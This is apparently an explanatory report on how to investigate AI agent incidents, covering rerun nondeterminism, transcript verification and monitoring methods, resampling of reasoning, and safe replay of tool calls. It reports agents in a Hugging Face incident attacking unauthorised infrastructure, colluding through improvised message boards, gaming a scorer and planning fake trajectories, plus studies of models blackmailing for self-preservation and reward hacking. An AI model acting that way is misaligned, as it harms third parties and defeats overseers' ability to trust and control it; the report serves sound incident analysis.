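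These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current ones repeat their output, but two findings probably still apply. Longer replies were less stable, which is a problem for agents that write out long reasoning. Llama 3 8B gave the same output every time when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, which fits the explanation that the variation comes mainly from how busy servers process requests.

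*Replayable Financial Agents* gives newer figures for whole agent runs. Qwen 2.5 7B, running locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed, made the same decision and used its tools in the same order in all eight runs of all 50 compliance cases. GPT-OSS 20B, with the same settings, repeated its decision on 86% of the cases. Gemini Pro, a hosted model also set to temperature zero, repeated its decision on 68% of its 44 cases and its tool order on 41%.

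Gemini Pro had only three runs per case, which makes it look more consistent than it would with more runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%.

### Seeds and version fingerprints

Some providers let the caller send a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. According to a post on the blog zansara, OpenAI describes its seed setting as best effort and warns that identical output is not guaranteed. OpenAI's responses also carry a system fingerprint, a label that changes when the company changes the system behind the service.

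The seed and the fingerprint are both worth storing with every model call, but neither makes a rerun exact. A seed repeats the random draws but has no effect on rounding. A changed fingerprint shows that the system is no longer the one that produced the original reply, but doesn't restore the old system. Even if the fingerprint is unchanged, the batch size may differ, because it varies from minute to minute on the same system.

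In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) test how well a seed reproduces a model's output under much better conditions, with the weights, the sampling method and the seed all known. For 250 ordinary responses from each of four models, a trusted server computed which token the seed should produce at every position.

| Model | Tokens that differed | Responses with at least one difference | Average differences per response |
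|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. They had roughly three to four times the token mismatch rate of the others, but four models are too few to show that the architecture caused the difference.

Even the steadiest model departed from its seed at some point in two out of five responses, though the responses were only a few hundred tokens long. In a free rerun, the first departure would become part of the text the model continues from, and everything after it could differ. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, likewise notes that one numerical error that changes a single token can make the rest of a reply diverge completely.

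### Small differences over a long run

Because each reply becomes part of the next input, a difference in one reply carries forward into every later reply. If each of *n* calls repeats exactly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole run repeats with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. For 50 calls with *p* = 0.98, the probability that the whole run repeats is 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36.

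| Chance that one call repeats | 4 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.98 | 92% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |

A run of 200 calls has an even chance of repeating only if each call repeats about 99.65% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, with a 58.8% chance of repeating each response, would repeat all four replies in the refund run about 12% of the time if the replies were of similar length.

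The formula also holds without independence if 0.98 is the chance that a call repeats when every earlier call has repeated, which is the only case that matters for an exact match. But giving every call the same chance is unrealistic. Most calls in a run are probably almost certain to repeat, and a few involve a near-tie. A run with 49 calls at 0.999 and one at 0.5 repeats about 48% of the time, and almost all the risk of a different result comes from that one call. It may well be the call the investigator cares about, since a decision the model nearly made differently is a plausible place for an incident to start.

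A model can take different steps each time it runs and still reach the same decision. In one set of tests in *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. These runs used the provider's default temperature, so ordinary random sampling explains some of the variation. On three cases, GPT-OSS 20B used its tools in the same order every time, but its decision changed between runs.

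Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest deciding beforehand which properties of a result matter and comparing only those. For the refund, these might be the number of refund requests, their amounts and the order number. Two reruns that differ only in the wording of the closing message would then count as the same, but a rerun that checks the order before asking for a second refund would count as different. Resampling, which the next section covers, is based on counting such outcomes over many reruns.

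### What an exact rerun needs

Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical completions show that exact repetition is possible for someone who controls everything. For a hosted model, control is divided.

| Requirement | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the weights are public |
| The numerical code, including the serving software and its libraries | The company that runs the servers |
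| The same type and number of GPUs | The company that runs the servers |
| The original batch sizes, or routines that ignore them | The company that runs the servers |
| The seed and the sampling method | The deployer may have the seed, and the company that runs the servers has the method |
| Every input, character for character | The deployer, except for anything the provider added |

The deployer of the refund agent could supply the inputs it assembled and perhaps a seed. The provider would have to supply everything else, and some of it may no longer exist. A provider has little reason to record the batch size of an ordinary request. *Dating the Model* notes that batch size, numerical precision and GPU model are often outside the user's control and that published experiments rarely report them.

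A deployer that runs a model with public weights on its own machines can control everything on the list. *Belief-State Engine* repeated some of its experiments on a model with public weights, partly so that readers could tell a quirk of the provider from a real effect.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on the first row. METR received a lot of evidence, but it could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Shutting down a model that has just taken part in an attack is a sensible precaution, and encrypting the weights preserves them, so whoever holds the key could in principle run the model again. Until that happens, nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model would respond to an input from the transcripts.

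GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part and was still available, but rerunning the main model's inputs on it would have shown only how GPT-5.6 Sol responds to them.

Restoring the main model would have let investigators rerun single model calls, but not the whole event. What an agent read on the message board depended on what hundreds of other agents had posted by then. Changing one message could have altered what many agents did next.

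### Checking recorded text against a model

An investigator who can't reproduce a reply may still be able to test whether the stated model could have written it. This matters if, for example, the refund agent's vendor quietly switched to a cheaper version of the model or somebody edited the transcript.

The method in *DiFR*, called Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of sampling. The server generates a random number for each possible token from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and chooses the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and reply into a trusted copy of the model, calculates the totals at each position, and measures how far the recorded token falls short of the best one:

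*δ* = max<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> + *T* *g*<sub>i</sub>) − (*y*<sub>r</sub> + *T* *g*<sub>r</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the random number for token *i*, and *r* is the recorded token. If the recorded token is the one the verifier would have chosen, *δ* is zero. Because the verifier always works from the recorded text, one mismatch doesn't affect later positions.

The numbers in this example are invented, with a temperature of 1.

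| Token | Score | Random number | Total | *δ* if this token is in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| "check" | 4.20 | 1.05 | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| "cancel" | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 4.00 |

A small rounding difference on the original server could explain a record that contains "check", but it would hardly explain one that contains "cancel". The verifier caps very large gaps, averages *δ* over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from servers known to be correct.

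Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with about a million tokens for each configuration. On correctly configured servers, more than 98% of the tokens matched. They then measured how well the method detected servers with deliberate faults, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and considering only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of correct batches. The method detected compression of the weights to four bits, a common way to save money, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler compression took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on the two smaller models. For the third, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard method could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the correct servers used different types of GPU.

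A single short reply like the one at E6 is therefore too little text to reveal a subtle substitution, though a long run would provide plenty. Crude editing should be easier to catch, because someone who rewrote a sentence without access to the model would repeatedly have to pick the exact token that the seed called for. This is an inference, since the experiments tested misconfigured servers, not forged transcripts.

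A high score would not show where the fault lay, because the calculation uses the recorded input, which may differ from what the model received. If the record lacked a summary, redacted an email address or left out a hidden date that the provider had added, there would be mismatches even if the model and the reply were genuine. The verifier needs the input as the model received it.

The test also needs the weights, the sampling method and, unless the temperature is zero, the seed. Karvonen and colleagues note that outsiders cannot check models whose weights are private. For the refund agent, only the provider might be able to run the test, and the provider may have an interest in the result. If the seed is missing, the verifier can instead measure how improbable the recorded tokens are under the model. However, this method needs about five to ten times as much text to detect some faults,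 and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

A second method in *DiFR* compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detects four-bit compression from only two tokens and does not need the seed, but the provider must have saved the fingerprints when it generated the reply. It also doesn't check that the model actually chose the recorded tokens.

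When such checks run continuously, even rare false alarms add up, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accumulate evidence over time. Since 41–87% of ordinary responses contain some mismatch, they decide whether a response is suspicious by the gap between the totals of the two best candidate tokens. In ordinary traffic, 10–40% of tokens differed where those totals were almost tied, and fewer than 0.1% did where they were furthest apart.

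For each of seven gap widths, the monitor estimates a cautious upper limit *q* on how often ordinary responses contain a mismatch at least that wide. The evidence starts at 1, and each new response multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is a weight that depends only on earlier responses. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is at its maximum of 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a response without one halves it. An alarm sounds when the average over the seven widths reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, and none occurred in 1,000 simulated streams of ordinary responses for each model.

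The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and servers remain similar to those used for calibration. Incidents often involve unusual inputs, so an alarm on an incident's transcripts would be a reason to look closer but not proof of tampering.

Several other methods need no access to the provider's servers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the frequency of each kind of answer with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-word answers to trivial questions. Both can show whether a vendor is serving the advertised model when the test is run. They can't establish which model wrote a particular reply in July, because they rely on many new answers and the July service may no longer exist.

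## Finding out why the agent acted as it did

Investigators may know which model wrote the second refund request and what input it had, but not why it made the request. They can look for an explanation in the reasoning text stored during the run, which, unlike reruns, comes from the incident itself. They can also rerun the model many times from the moment before the decision to see how it tends to behave, and change one event in the reruns while keeping the rest to see what that behaviour depends on.

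### Raw, summarised and encrypted reasoning

Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model generated it. A provider may withhold it and supply a summary, an encrypted copy that only the provider can read, or both. Users of OpenAI's Codex get both. Deployers who run a model with public weights on their own machines get the raw text, because their software generates it. METR had raw reasoning for the Hugging Face transcripts because OpenAI gave it special access.

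A summary of the agent's reasoning can omit a detail that an investigator needs. Suppose the refund agent's raw reasoning before E6 was "Timed out. Money may have moved. Customer is waiting, try again", and the summary was "Retrying the refund after a timeout". The raw text shows that the model noted the risk and retried anyway, which is an error of decision. From the summary alone, an investigator could not tell this from a misreading of the timeout. An encrypted copy of the raw reasoning is still worth storing, because the provider may be able to decrypt it for an investigation, and because it is part of the model's later inputs if the harness sends it back.

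Raw text can also be hard to interpret. The agents in the Hugging Face case reasoned in clipped notes full of their own jargon. When one wrote that it could intercept a command, METR was unsure whether the agent meant to fake its own submission or to interfere with the system that would score it.

### What the reasoning showed in the Hugging Face attack

The hacking exercises came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each one required an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some exercises were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours of the first post on the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise, and one had checked the method against a real flag. An agent that submitted a calculated flag would have passed. Instead, hundreds of agents kept working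 for days and attacked another company.

An investigator would struggle to explain this from the tool calls alone. The agents' reasoning and messages show that they falsely believed the scorer would read their transcripts. They had concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would look for the first appearance of the flag and fail any agent that had not obtained it through the specified weakness. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned".

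OpenAI describes its models as "highly explicit" about the deception in their reasoning, and one agent considered planting a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. The agents also knew that the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR ran classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its exercise.

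A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked system, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access). But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, this evidence points to an error of decision rather than an error of understanding about the limits of the task.

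The agents' motives are less certain. METR had an analysis agent tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one tag.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
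| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% of the agents, this was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail.

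OpenAI, by contrast, says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions. Both accounts describe the same incident and draw partly on the same transcripts. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions out of reach would do little to stop agents that mainly wanted to study the scorer. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had their flags, but its two leading categories overlap, as METR acknowledges. An agent that downloaded records of other agents' runs might have wanted the answers in them, clues to how the scorer had judged those runs, or both.

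An agent's stated plan is easier to verify than its stated motive, because investigators can compare the plan with what the agent did next. If an agent writes that it will fake a command's output and the next output is fake, the reasoning and the action support each other. But if it writes that it joined the attack to help its peers, no later action confirms that this was the reason. It might have joined because training had made it likely to follow any coordinator, for example.

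The absence of a stated motive in an agent's reasoning is also weak evidence that it had no such motive. METR found only rare and faint reasoning about hiding from humans, and OpenAI reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But the strongest examples METR found were in what agents did, such as giving malicious files bland, false descriptions.

METR does not know why the agents did not disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. It suggests that they may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, or may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. An investigator should not assume that agents from other developers will be as candid.

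### Reruns from the point of decision

An exact rerun of a decision, like playback, would only repeat the words. It would confirm that the model can produce the reply at E6 from that input, but it would not show how likely the model was to give that reply or which part of the input mattered.

Resampling estimates how often the agent would act the same way in the same situation. Suppose that 40 of 50 reruns of the input that preceded E6 contain a second refund request. The incident was then the normal result of that situation, and the company should expect more double payments whenever the payment service is slow. If only one of the 50 reruns contained the request, the incident would be a rare event. The company might still need to act, because a 2% chance across 1,000 timeouts comes to about 20 double payments.

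A small number of reruns gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent takes an action. If the agent makes a request in 40 of 50 reruns, the true rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. If it makes no second request in any of the 50, the true rate of second requests could still be as high as about 6%.

An investigator with the raw reasoning can also resample from points inside it by keeping the first few sentences, letting the model write the rest, and recording how often the run ends in a second refund. In this invented example, each row is based on 100 continuations.

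| Reasoning kept from the record | Continuations with a second refund |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| "The refund call timed out." | 81 |
| … "So the customer has not been paid." | 97 |
| … "I should finish the task." | 97 |

The chance of a second refund rises sharply once the model has written that the customer has not been paid. The sentence about finishing the task has no measurable effect on that chance, although a reader of the transcript might have taken it for the motive. An investigator who has only a summary or an encrypted copy cannot run this test, because it requires cutting the raw text at a chosen sentence.

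Nobody could resample the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but comparing the many agents involved is a crude substitute. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. This suggests a common tendency rather than a few unusual runs. It is weaker evidence than 533 separate reruns would be, because the agents were reading one another's messages and one coordinator could have persuaded many of them at once.

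### Testing stated reasons

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model states affect what it does. They took a scenario from earlier research in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Four reasoning models with public weights each produced 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. From each sentence in these chains, the researchers generated 100 new continuations and had another model sort the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

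Deleting a sentence is not enough to measure its effect, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea:

*D* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub> ln(*q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

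Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of continuations with outcome *i* when the sentence is present, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share when nothing like it appears in the rest of the reasoning. *D* is zero if removing the idea does not change these shares.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes at even odds, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the man a threat, had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is more like a rationalisation after the fact than a cause.

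That conclusion depends on the stricter method, which stopped the idea from returning. A simpler version of the measure, which let it return, gave roughly equal importance to every kind of sentence. The experiment also removed statements about survival from the reasoning but left the scenario in the prompt unchanged. It therefore shows that those statements had little effect, but not whether the threat to the model influenced its choice. An investigator would test that by taking the threat out of the prompt.

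Another experiment in the paper looked at influences that the reasoning never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the text.

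The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was moved, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and no single sentence accounted for its influence. Models often write "Wait" when they begin to question their own reasoning, and the word appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

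This is harder for an investigator to deal with than an outright lie, because each sentence can look reasonable while the reasoning as a whole is biased. If the refund agent's system prompt told it to resolve complaints quickly, that instruction could have made it less likely to stop and check the first refund, and its reasoning might never have mentioned speed. The paper shows that such influence occurs, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose questions and examples that had this property. The model was also small by current standards.

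The paper's study of job applications shows how resampling can find a pattern that no single transcript contains. A small model decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level computing job. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for instance, greatly reduced that chance. They report that the names changed the reasoning and that these changes help explain the bias in the decisions, although models almost never mention race or gender as a reason.

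### Changing one event

To test the wording of the timeout message in the refund case, an investigator compares reruns with two versions of it, in five steps.

1. Decide what to count before running anything. Here it is whether the model's next tool call is another refund on order 4417.
2. Take the assembled input that preceded E6, without the reasoning that the model generated before its recorded reply.
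3. Change one event in a copy of that input. The original message was "timeout", and the new one is "timeout, refund may have been processed".
4. Rerun both versions the same number of times, alternating between them, so that any change in the provider's service affects both equally.
5. Compare the two rates and calculate the margin of error.

Each rerun ends at the model's next request, which the harness does not carry out, so no money moves. The results here are invented.

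| Timeout message | Second refund requested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "timeout" | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| "timeout, refund may have been processed" | 15 of 50 | 30% |

The difference is 50 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.086,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 33 to about 67 points. Chance alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and the wording of the message affects the decision. A smaller effect would need more reruns. To measure a difference to within ten points when both rates are near 50%, the investigator would need about 190 reruns of each version.

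The same figures give a range for the chance that the longer message would have prevented the second refund in the run that cost $80. If 100 runs like the recorded one were each done with both messages, the original message would lead to 80 second refunds and the longer one to 30. The longer message would have prevented at least 50 of the 80, because at most 30 could still have happened with it. It could have prevented at most 70, because only 70 of the runs with it have no second refund. So the chance is between 50/80 and 70/80, or about 63% to 88%, before allowing for sampling error. An incident report could therefore say that the original message probably caused the second refund, but not that it certainly did.

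The other 15 requests show that a clearer message would not solve the problem, so the investigator might test the system prompt next. Suppose that 50 reruns with the original message and a new rule, "check the order before repeating a refund", produce 4 second refunds. The rule then lowers the rate by 72 percentage points, and the new message lowers it by 50. Either change would have prevented many double refunds, but the two reductions are not shares of blame, because they add up to 122 points and the original rate was only 80%.

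As a control, the investigator can replace "timeout" with a phrase that means the same thing, such as "the request timed out". If this moved the rate by 20 points, the model would be sensitive to trivial differences in wording, and the effect of the longer message would be weaker evidence that its content mattered. Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false finding. An investigator who tries 20 edits with no real effect, and accepts any result that clears the usual 5% threshold, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent cause.

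Editing the model's own reasoning is riskier than editing a tool result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or alternatives into the reasoning of models heading for blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains of thought changed the outcome very little, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. An investigator who wrote "the money may already have moved" into the refund agent's reasoning and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the thought was irrelevant.

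The model's own sentences affected the text just around the insertion slightly more than sentences from other sources did. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of its own sentences led to a change of plan, compared with 62–65% of the others. The difference was clearer in the final outcomes.

Tool results don't raise this difficulty in the same form, since the model never writes them, but an edited result has to be one the tool could plausibly have returned. The investigator also has to remove anything later in the input that refers to the original result. If the investigator changed the order record at E3 but kept reasoning that described the original record, the model's input would contain a contradiction that wasn't there in the incident.

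Several research tools automate this kind of test to locate the step where a run went wrong. Chawla and Koul name DoVer and REFLECT among the methods that do this by rewinding or editing part of a recorded run. The refund case shows why there may not be a single faulty step. A clearer message at E5 would often have prevented the second payment, and so would a rule in the system prompt or a customer message at E1 that said "refund me once only", though nobody would call the customer's original message faulty. A test can show that a step made a difference, but calling the step faulty also requires a standard for what the customer, the tool's author or the model should have done.

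### From one incident to a tendency

METR published a proposal in July 2026 for investigating why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

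The proposal has two sets of questions. The first is about the behaviour itself, including which models took part, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

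To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, and the ability to search the training data with classifiers. More thorough work would include ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model differs. This applies the changed-event test to the model's training, and is far more expensive than editing a timeout message. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

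METR's work at OpenAI was relatively narrow. It covered the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning, but not whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how the behaviour arose in training. Testing whether they would have gone further would have required access to the main model.

OpenAI looked for causes in the training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the code into its answer, and received a reward. OpenAI says that cheating, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's history, became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also believes that agents learned to improvise message boards because other training had rewarded them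 for cooperating through an official tool. These causes are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of trends and examples, and OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the suspect exercises to test them.

There is stronger evidence that impossible exercises played a part, a question METR examined at OpenAI's request. Of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Difficulty alone may explain some of the gap, since agents that solve their exercise quickly have less time to look for help. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. A direct test would be to give the same model repaired versions of the impossible exercises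 and count how often it still looked for a way out.

### The same test with a production harness

OpenAI made one such comparison, in the evaluation where attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Its technical report gives a similar result for Codex, where the tendency can drop to less than 1% of its baseline level. The baseline used a lighter, generic system prompt of the kind OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The report describes the experiments as preliminary.

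An effect that large would mean that the agents' circumstances mattered a great deal and that the model's training cannot fully explain their behavior. OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the result does not show which change mattered. Codex's prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, which could account for much of the fall, but a harness can also change which tools an agent has and how long it works. Testing each new harness with the old prompt, and the old harness with each new prompt, would separate the effects.

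The published figures also omit the number of runs and the name of the model. Suppose half the baseline runs compromised infrastructure. A hundredfold fall would bring the rate to one run in 200. If OpenAI had made 200 runs with the production harness and seen no compromise, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, a fall of only about 33-fold. The model matters because by July 25, five days after linking its agents to the intrusion, OpenAI had shut down the one that drove the attack. If the comparison used a different model, it is weaker evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

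### When the model suspects a test

A common objection to all these experiments is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The Hugging Face case shows that this worry is reasonable, because the agents knew they were being scored and a mistaken idea of how the scoring worked shaped most of what they did. A model that took a rerun for a test might behave better than it did in the incident, or it might treat the rerun as a game in which breaking rules was harmless. Either reaction could distort OpenAI's comparison if the production prompt made the exercise look more like work for a real customer.

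The objection is weakest against a plain rerun. If the investigator sends exactly the input that preceded E6, that input gives the same evidence about whether the situation is real as it did originally, so any suspicion it arouses was probably present in the original run too. The danger grows as the investigator departs from the record, for example by replacing the customer's address with "[removed]", changing the date, or continuing the run against an imitation of the payment service that answers every request instantly.

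Searching the new reasoning for remarks about tests is useful, but it can only confirm that the model suspected a test, not rule it out. The hints in *Thought Branches* changed a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning, and a suspicion could do the same. A better check is to vary the suspicion like any other event. The investigator could add a line to the refund agent's input stating that the order is part of a test, then replace it with a line stating that the order is real. If the original and both altered versions each produce about 40 second refunds in 50 reruns, suspicion probably has little influence on this decision. If the rate falls to 10 in 50 when the input says the order is a test, the investigator has to assume that any reruns that might look artificial probably underestimate how often the agent issues second refunds to real customers.

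## Tool calls that change the world, and idempotency

The reruns described so far stop at the model's next request, so the harness never issues a refund. An investigator who wants to follow the agent further must decide which tool calls the harness may carry out again. That depends on what happens when a call runs twice, which was also the problem at E6.

### Idempotent operations

An operation is idempotent if performing it twice leaves the same state as performing it once. If *x* is the state of the world and *f*(*x*) is the state after the operation, then

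*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Setting the status of order 4417 to "refunded" is idempotent, because the second attempt changes nothing. Paying the customer $80 is not, because each payment adds another $80. Idempotency depends only on the resulting state, so a call can be idempotent even if its replies differ. For example, deleting a file twice may return "deleted" and then "no such file", but the file is gone either way.

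The equation covers only repeats with nothing in between. Suppose an agent sets a customer's address to Oak Street and the reply gets lost. A colleague then corrects the address to Elm Street, and the agent retries. Setting an address is idempotent, yet the retry restores the wrong address. If *f* is the agent's call and *g* is the colleague's correction, the retry is safe only if *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), which is false here.

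*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) shows that idempotence alone does not make a retry safe. It tested nine workflows in which a write had finished but its reply never arrived. A program that allowed a retry whenever the tool was idempotent completed all nine, but in three it broke a goal the system had already acknowledged as complete. A stricter rule, which allowed a retry only where the tools' contracts justified it, completed six and broke no acknowledged goals.

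### Four kinds of tool call

| Kind of call | Example | What a replay may do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up order 4417 | Supply the recorded reply |
| Idempotent write | Set the order's status to "refunded" | Supply the recorded reply, or repeat the write on a disposable copy |
| Non-idempotent write | Pay $80, send an email | Supply the recorded reply, or send the request to an imitation of the service |
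| Write that can be compensated | Charge a card, which a refund can offset | The same as for a non-idempotent write |

The last kind overlaps with the two above it. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for long-running agents, lists both idempotency and compensation as ways to handle effects outside the agent's own system. But compensation adds a second event without removing the first. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services and counted every effect in a ledger the agents could not see. The count included duplicates an agent later reversed, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

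An investigator cannot classify a call by the tool's name alone. Li's simulated billing service treats refunds as idempotent, but the payment service in the refund case pays each time it receives a request. A shell command can list files or delete them, and a browser click can open a menu or place an order. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* tested a page that saved a change five seconds after a click. In all three trials, the browser tool reported a successful click before the page saved the change. An investigator who checked the state only when the reply arrived would have classified the click as a read.

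Even a genuine read request can change what a system stores. In the Hugging Face case, some agents communicated by requesting web pages with invented names through Artifactory, which stored the names where other agents could see them. According to METR, the first message board in that episode worked this way, about five hours before the main one existed.

### Why reads belong in the record

The event record needs to include the results of reads as well as writes, because an order can change after the agent looks it up. At E3 the agent read that order 4417 was paid and not refunded. The same lookup today would show two refunds, and a model given that result in a rerun would have no reason to issue a refund. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the agent's behaviour was a rare accident. Web pages also change, and often no earlier version is available to consult.

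A database with a full history does not solve this either, because a read can lag behind the data. Some services answer searches from a copy that they update every few minutes. In Li's simulated mail service, a sent message took 120 seconds to appear in a search. An agent that searched after one minute would find nothing, although the service's history would show that the message already existed. Investigators can learn what the agent saw only from the recorded reply.

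Such delays cause errors. Li studied cases in which the reply to a write was lost and the agent checked whether the write had succeeded before trying again. Agents still duplicated the write 13.4% of the time when the check could return outdated results, compared with 0.8% when it was always up to date.

### What the timeout at E5 leaves open

The timeout at E5 was compatible with three states of the world.

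| What happened to the first request | What the harness received | Result of a second, ordinary refund request |
|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never pay | Timeout | The customer receives $80 |
| It paid, and the reply got lost | Timeout | The customer receives $160 |
| It is still in progress and will pay later | Timeout | The customer receives $160 |

The second row describes what happened, but neither the model nor the harness could detect this. Li confirmed this limitation by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had gone through. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of runs in identical situations, so the hidden difference had no visible effect.

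*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for judging a retry under this uncertainty. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or if the first attempt has ended without an effect in every state of the world compatible with the evidence. By this rule E6 was unjustified, because the service gave no guarantee and two of the three rows fail the second condition. E6 would have been unjustified even if the first payment had failed and the customer had received exactly $80, so an investigator can apply the rule without relying on hindsight.

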